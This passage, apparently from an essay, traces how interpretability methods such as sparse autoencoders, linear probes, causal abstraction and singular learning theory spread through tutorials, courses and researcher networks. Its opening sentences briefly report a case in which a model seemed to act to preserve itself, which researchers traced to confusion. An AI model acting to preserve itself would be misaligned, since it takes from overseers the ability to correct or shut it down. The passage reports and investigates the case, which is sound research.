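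The team also used methods that many people wouldn't call interpretability. When investigating a model that seemed to be acting to preserve itself, the team first read the model's written reasoning and changed the prompt. This showed that the model was confused, so the team stopped there.

DeepMind's researchers had invested heavily in SAEs but gave them a lower priority, partly because of evidence from outside the laboratory, including the work of Wu and colleagues at Stanford. This fits the explanation that researchers try whatever looks best and move on when it disappoints. But newcomers seem to move on more slowly. In his September 2025 guide, Nanda wrote that he often sees them working on older topics that he no longer considers productive, and he described incremental SAE research as a fad that was nearly over. He blames the delay on people catching up with the literature. A beginner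 can get an outdated idea from a two-year-old paper as easily as from a tutorial.

### What the courses taught

| Technique | Tutorials of 2022–2023 | Nanda's 2025 guide | ARENA's interpretability chapter in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Central | Essential | Section 1.4 |
| Direct logit attribution | Central | Nice to have | Section 1.2 |
| Maximally activating examples | Available through Neuroscope | Essential | No set of their own |
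| Linear probes | No ARENA set of their own | Essential | New set in section 1.3 |
| SAEs | Exercises from late 2023 | Essential to use, but not to train | Sections 1.3 and 1.4 |
| Attribution graphs | Did not exist | Recommended for research | New set in section 1.4 |
| Activation oracles | Did not exist | Did not exist | New set in section 1.3 |

Maximally activating examples are the texts on which a neuron or feature is most active, and researchers read them to guess what it represents. The table gives little evidence that teaching material confined people to a few methods, at least over several years. Learners could choose from more techniques in 2026 than in 2022, and most of the older techniques remained. Nanda still treats patching as essential in his guide, even though he no longer thinks finding another circuit is enough for a new paper.

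The order in which methods entered the curriculum is more revealing. Exercises on SAEs appeared within about two months of Anthropic's paper, and exercises on activation oracles within a few months of the paper on them. Linear probes are much older than both, need less compute and are easier to explain. Yet ARENA gave them their own exercise set only in February 2026, 11 months after the DeepMind team reported how well they worked. If course writers had chosen the best methods for beginners, probes would surely have come earlier.

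McDougall probably followed the interests of prominent researchers, including his colleagues. His decision to leave out causal tracing, which few people still worked on, also fits this explanation. Following researchers' interests is sensible for a course that prepares people to join the field, but it can help keep unpopular methods unpopular.

After the negative results, Nanda still wanted people to learn SAEs, but he changed his advice on how. In his 2025 guide he tells readers to understand the method's strengths and weaknesses and to practise using an SAE that someone else has trained, but not to worry about training their own. ARENA also kept its SAE exercises. SAEs remain useful for exploration, and attribution graphs rely on closely related methods, so continuing to teach SAEs doesn't show that teachers were slow to react to the evidence.

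### The same names on papers and tutorials

The influence of tutorials is harder to separate from that of laboratories because some of the same people worked on both. When AXRP (2023), an AI safety podcast, interviewed Nanda that February, he was working independently and had already produced TransformerLens, the glossary and the list of 200 problems. He later led DeepMind's team, mentored researchers through MATS, and co-wrote both Gemma Scope and the papers critical of SAEs.

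Nanda is the clearest case, but there are others. McDougall founded ARENA, contributed to Anthropic's 2024 paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, and then helped write up DeepMind's negative results. Arthur Conmy worked on the indirect object circuit, ACDC, Gemma Scope and the negative results. Joseph Bloom, a former ARENA participant, later helped describe feature absorption. Bloom, Conmy and Nanda also joined Sharkey and many others in writing the 2025 paper on open problems. Sharkey had supervised the MATS paper that helped popularize SAEs.

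A learner could therefore meet the same few people's preferences in a library, a course, a reading list and a mentor's advice, and mistake the repetition for broad agreement. Nanda warns readers about his own part in this. He calls his 2025 guide deliberately very opinionated, again apologises for linking to his own work, and asks people to treat his views on fads as nudges, since he may be wrong. His criticism of SAE research includes papers he worked on. He also tells readers not to defer too much to the open problems paper, because he thinks its many authors often had strong opinions about their own sections.

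These warnings are honest, but beginners who can't yet judge the methods will probably follow the recommendation anyway. One advantage of the overlap is that news of a mistake travels quickly. Nanda helped publish the evidence against SAEs in early 2025 and had changed his advice to newcomers by September. He said he had worded the DeepMind post slightly provocatively to help the field shift, and he thought the field had since corrected a fair bit. People who now move to probes and proxy tasks may still be following Nanda. Barez and colleagues describe pragmatic work of this kind as just one of six directions in the field.

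### Approaches with few tutorials

ARENA's main interpretability sections have no exercise sets dedicated to causal abstraction, parameter decomposition or singular learning theory, and none of the three is on Nanda's list of essential techniques. Barez and colleagues include a long chapter mainly about SAEs and related methods, but they put the basics of causal abstraction and a central quantity from singular learning theory in an appendix.

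Causal abstraction is a formal way to test whether a simple algorithm describes what a network does. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two before adding the third. They run it on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, then copy the activation that supposedly holds the first sum from the second run into the first. If they are right, the network should now answer 9 + 3 = 12. This is activation patching with an exact prediction. The general theory is demanding, but someone who has finished ARENA's patching exercises could run this test in an afternoon, using free software such as pyvene, the library that Wu and colleagues used. A lack of beginner material is therefore a better explanation than difficulty for the basic method's apparently small following. That following may also be larger than it looks, because many people use activation patching without calling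 it causal abstraction.

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts, whereas an SAE splits its activations. In the simplest version, the researcher writes a weight matrix as a sum, $W=W_1+W_2+\dots+W_k$, and looks for parts such that each input needs only a few of them. If $W_3$ matters only for closing brackets, removing it should leave the rest of the model's behaviour almost unchanged. Nanda's 2025 guide mentions one such method as a meaningfully different approach worth trying. Newness probably explains the approach's small following better than a lack of tutorials does, since SAEs were also obscure two years before their craze.

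Singular learning theory is harder. It studies models in which many different settings of the weights give the same behaviour, as they do in neural networks. One of its main quantities, the local learning coefficient $\lambda$, describes how much room there is to change the weights without doing much damage. In simple cases, the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly like

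$$V(\varepsilon)\propto\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

Take a model with one weight, $w$, and a minimum loss of zero. If the loss is $w^2$, keeping it below 0.0001 requires $w$ to lie between −0.01 and 0.01, and $\lambda$ is 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$, the limits are −0.1 and 0.1, and $\lambda$ is 1/4. The second range is ten times as wide, so in this sense the second model's solution is simpler. Researchers can track $\lambda$ during training to look for moments when a network's internal structure changes. But a real network has millions of weights, so they have to estimate $\lambda$ by sampling, and the proofs behind it use algebraic geometry. A notebook could teach people to run the estimate, but they would struggle to tell when it was wrong.

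Difficulty alone doesn't explain which methods become popular, though. SAEs are harder to train than linear probes and need far more compute, yet they became a craze, while ARENA had no exercise set on probes for years. SAEs also had impressive examples, free models to download and the backing of two leading laboratories, which causal abstraction mostly lacked. ARENA could test how much a tutorial adds by writing a one-day set on the three-number example and checking whether participants who take it use causal abstraction in their capstone projects.
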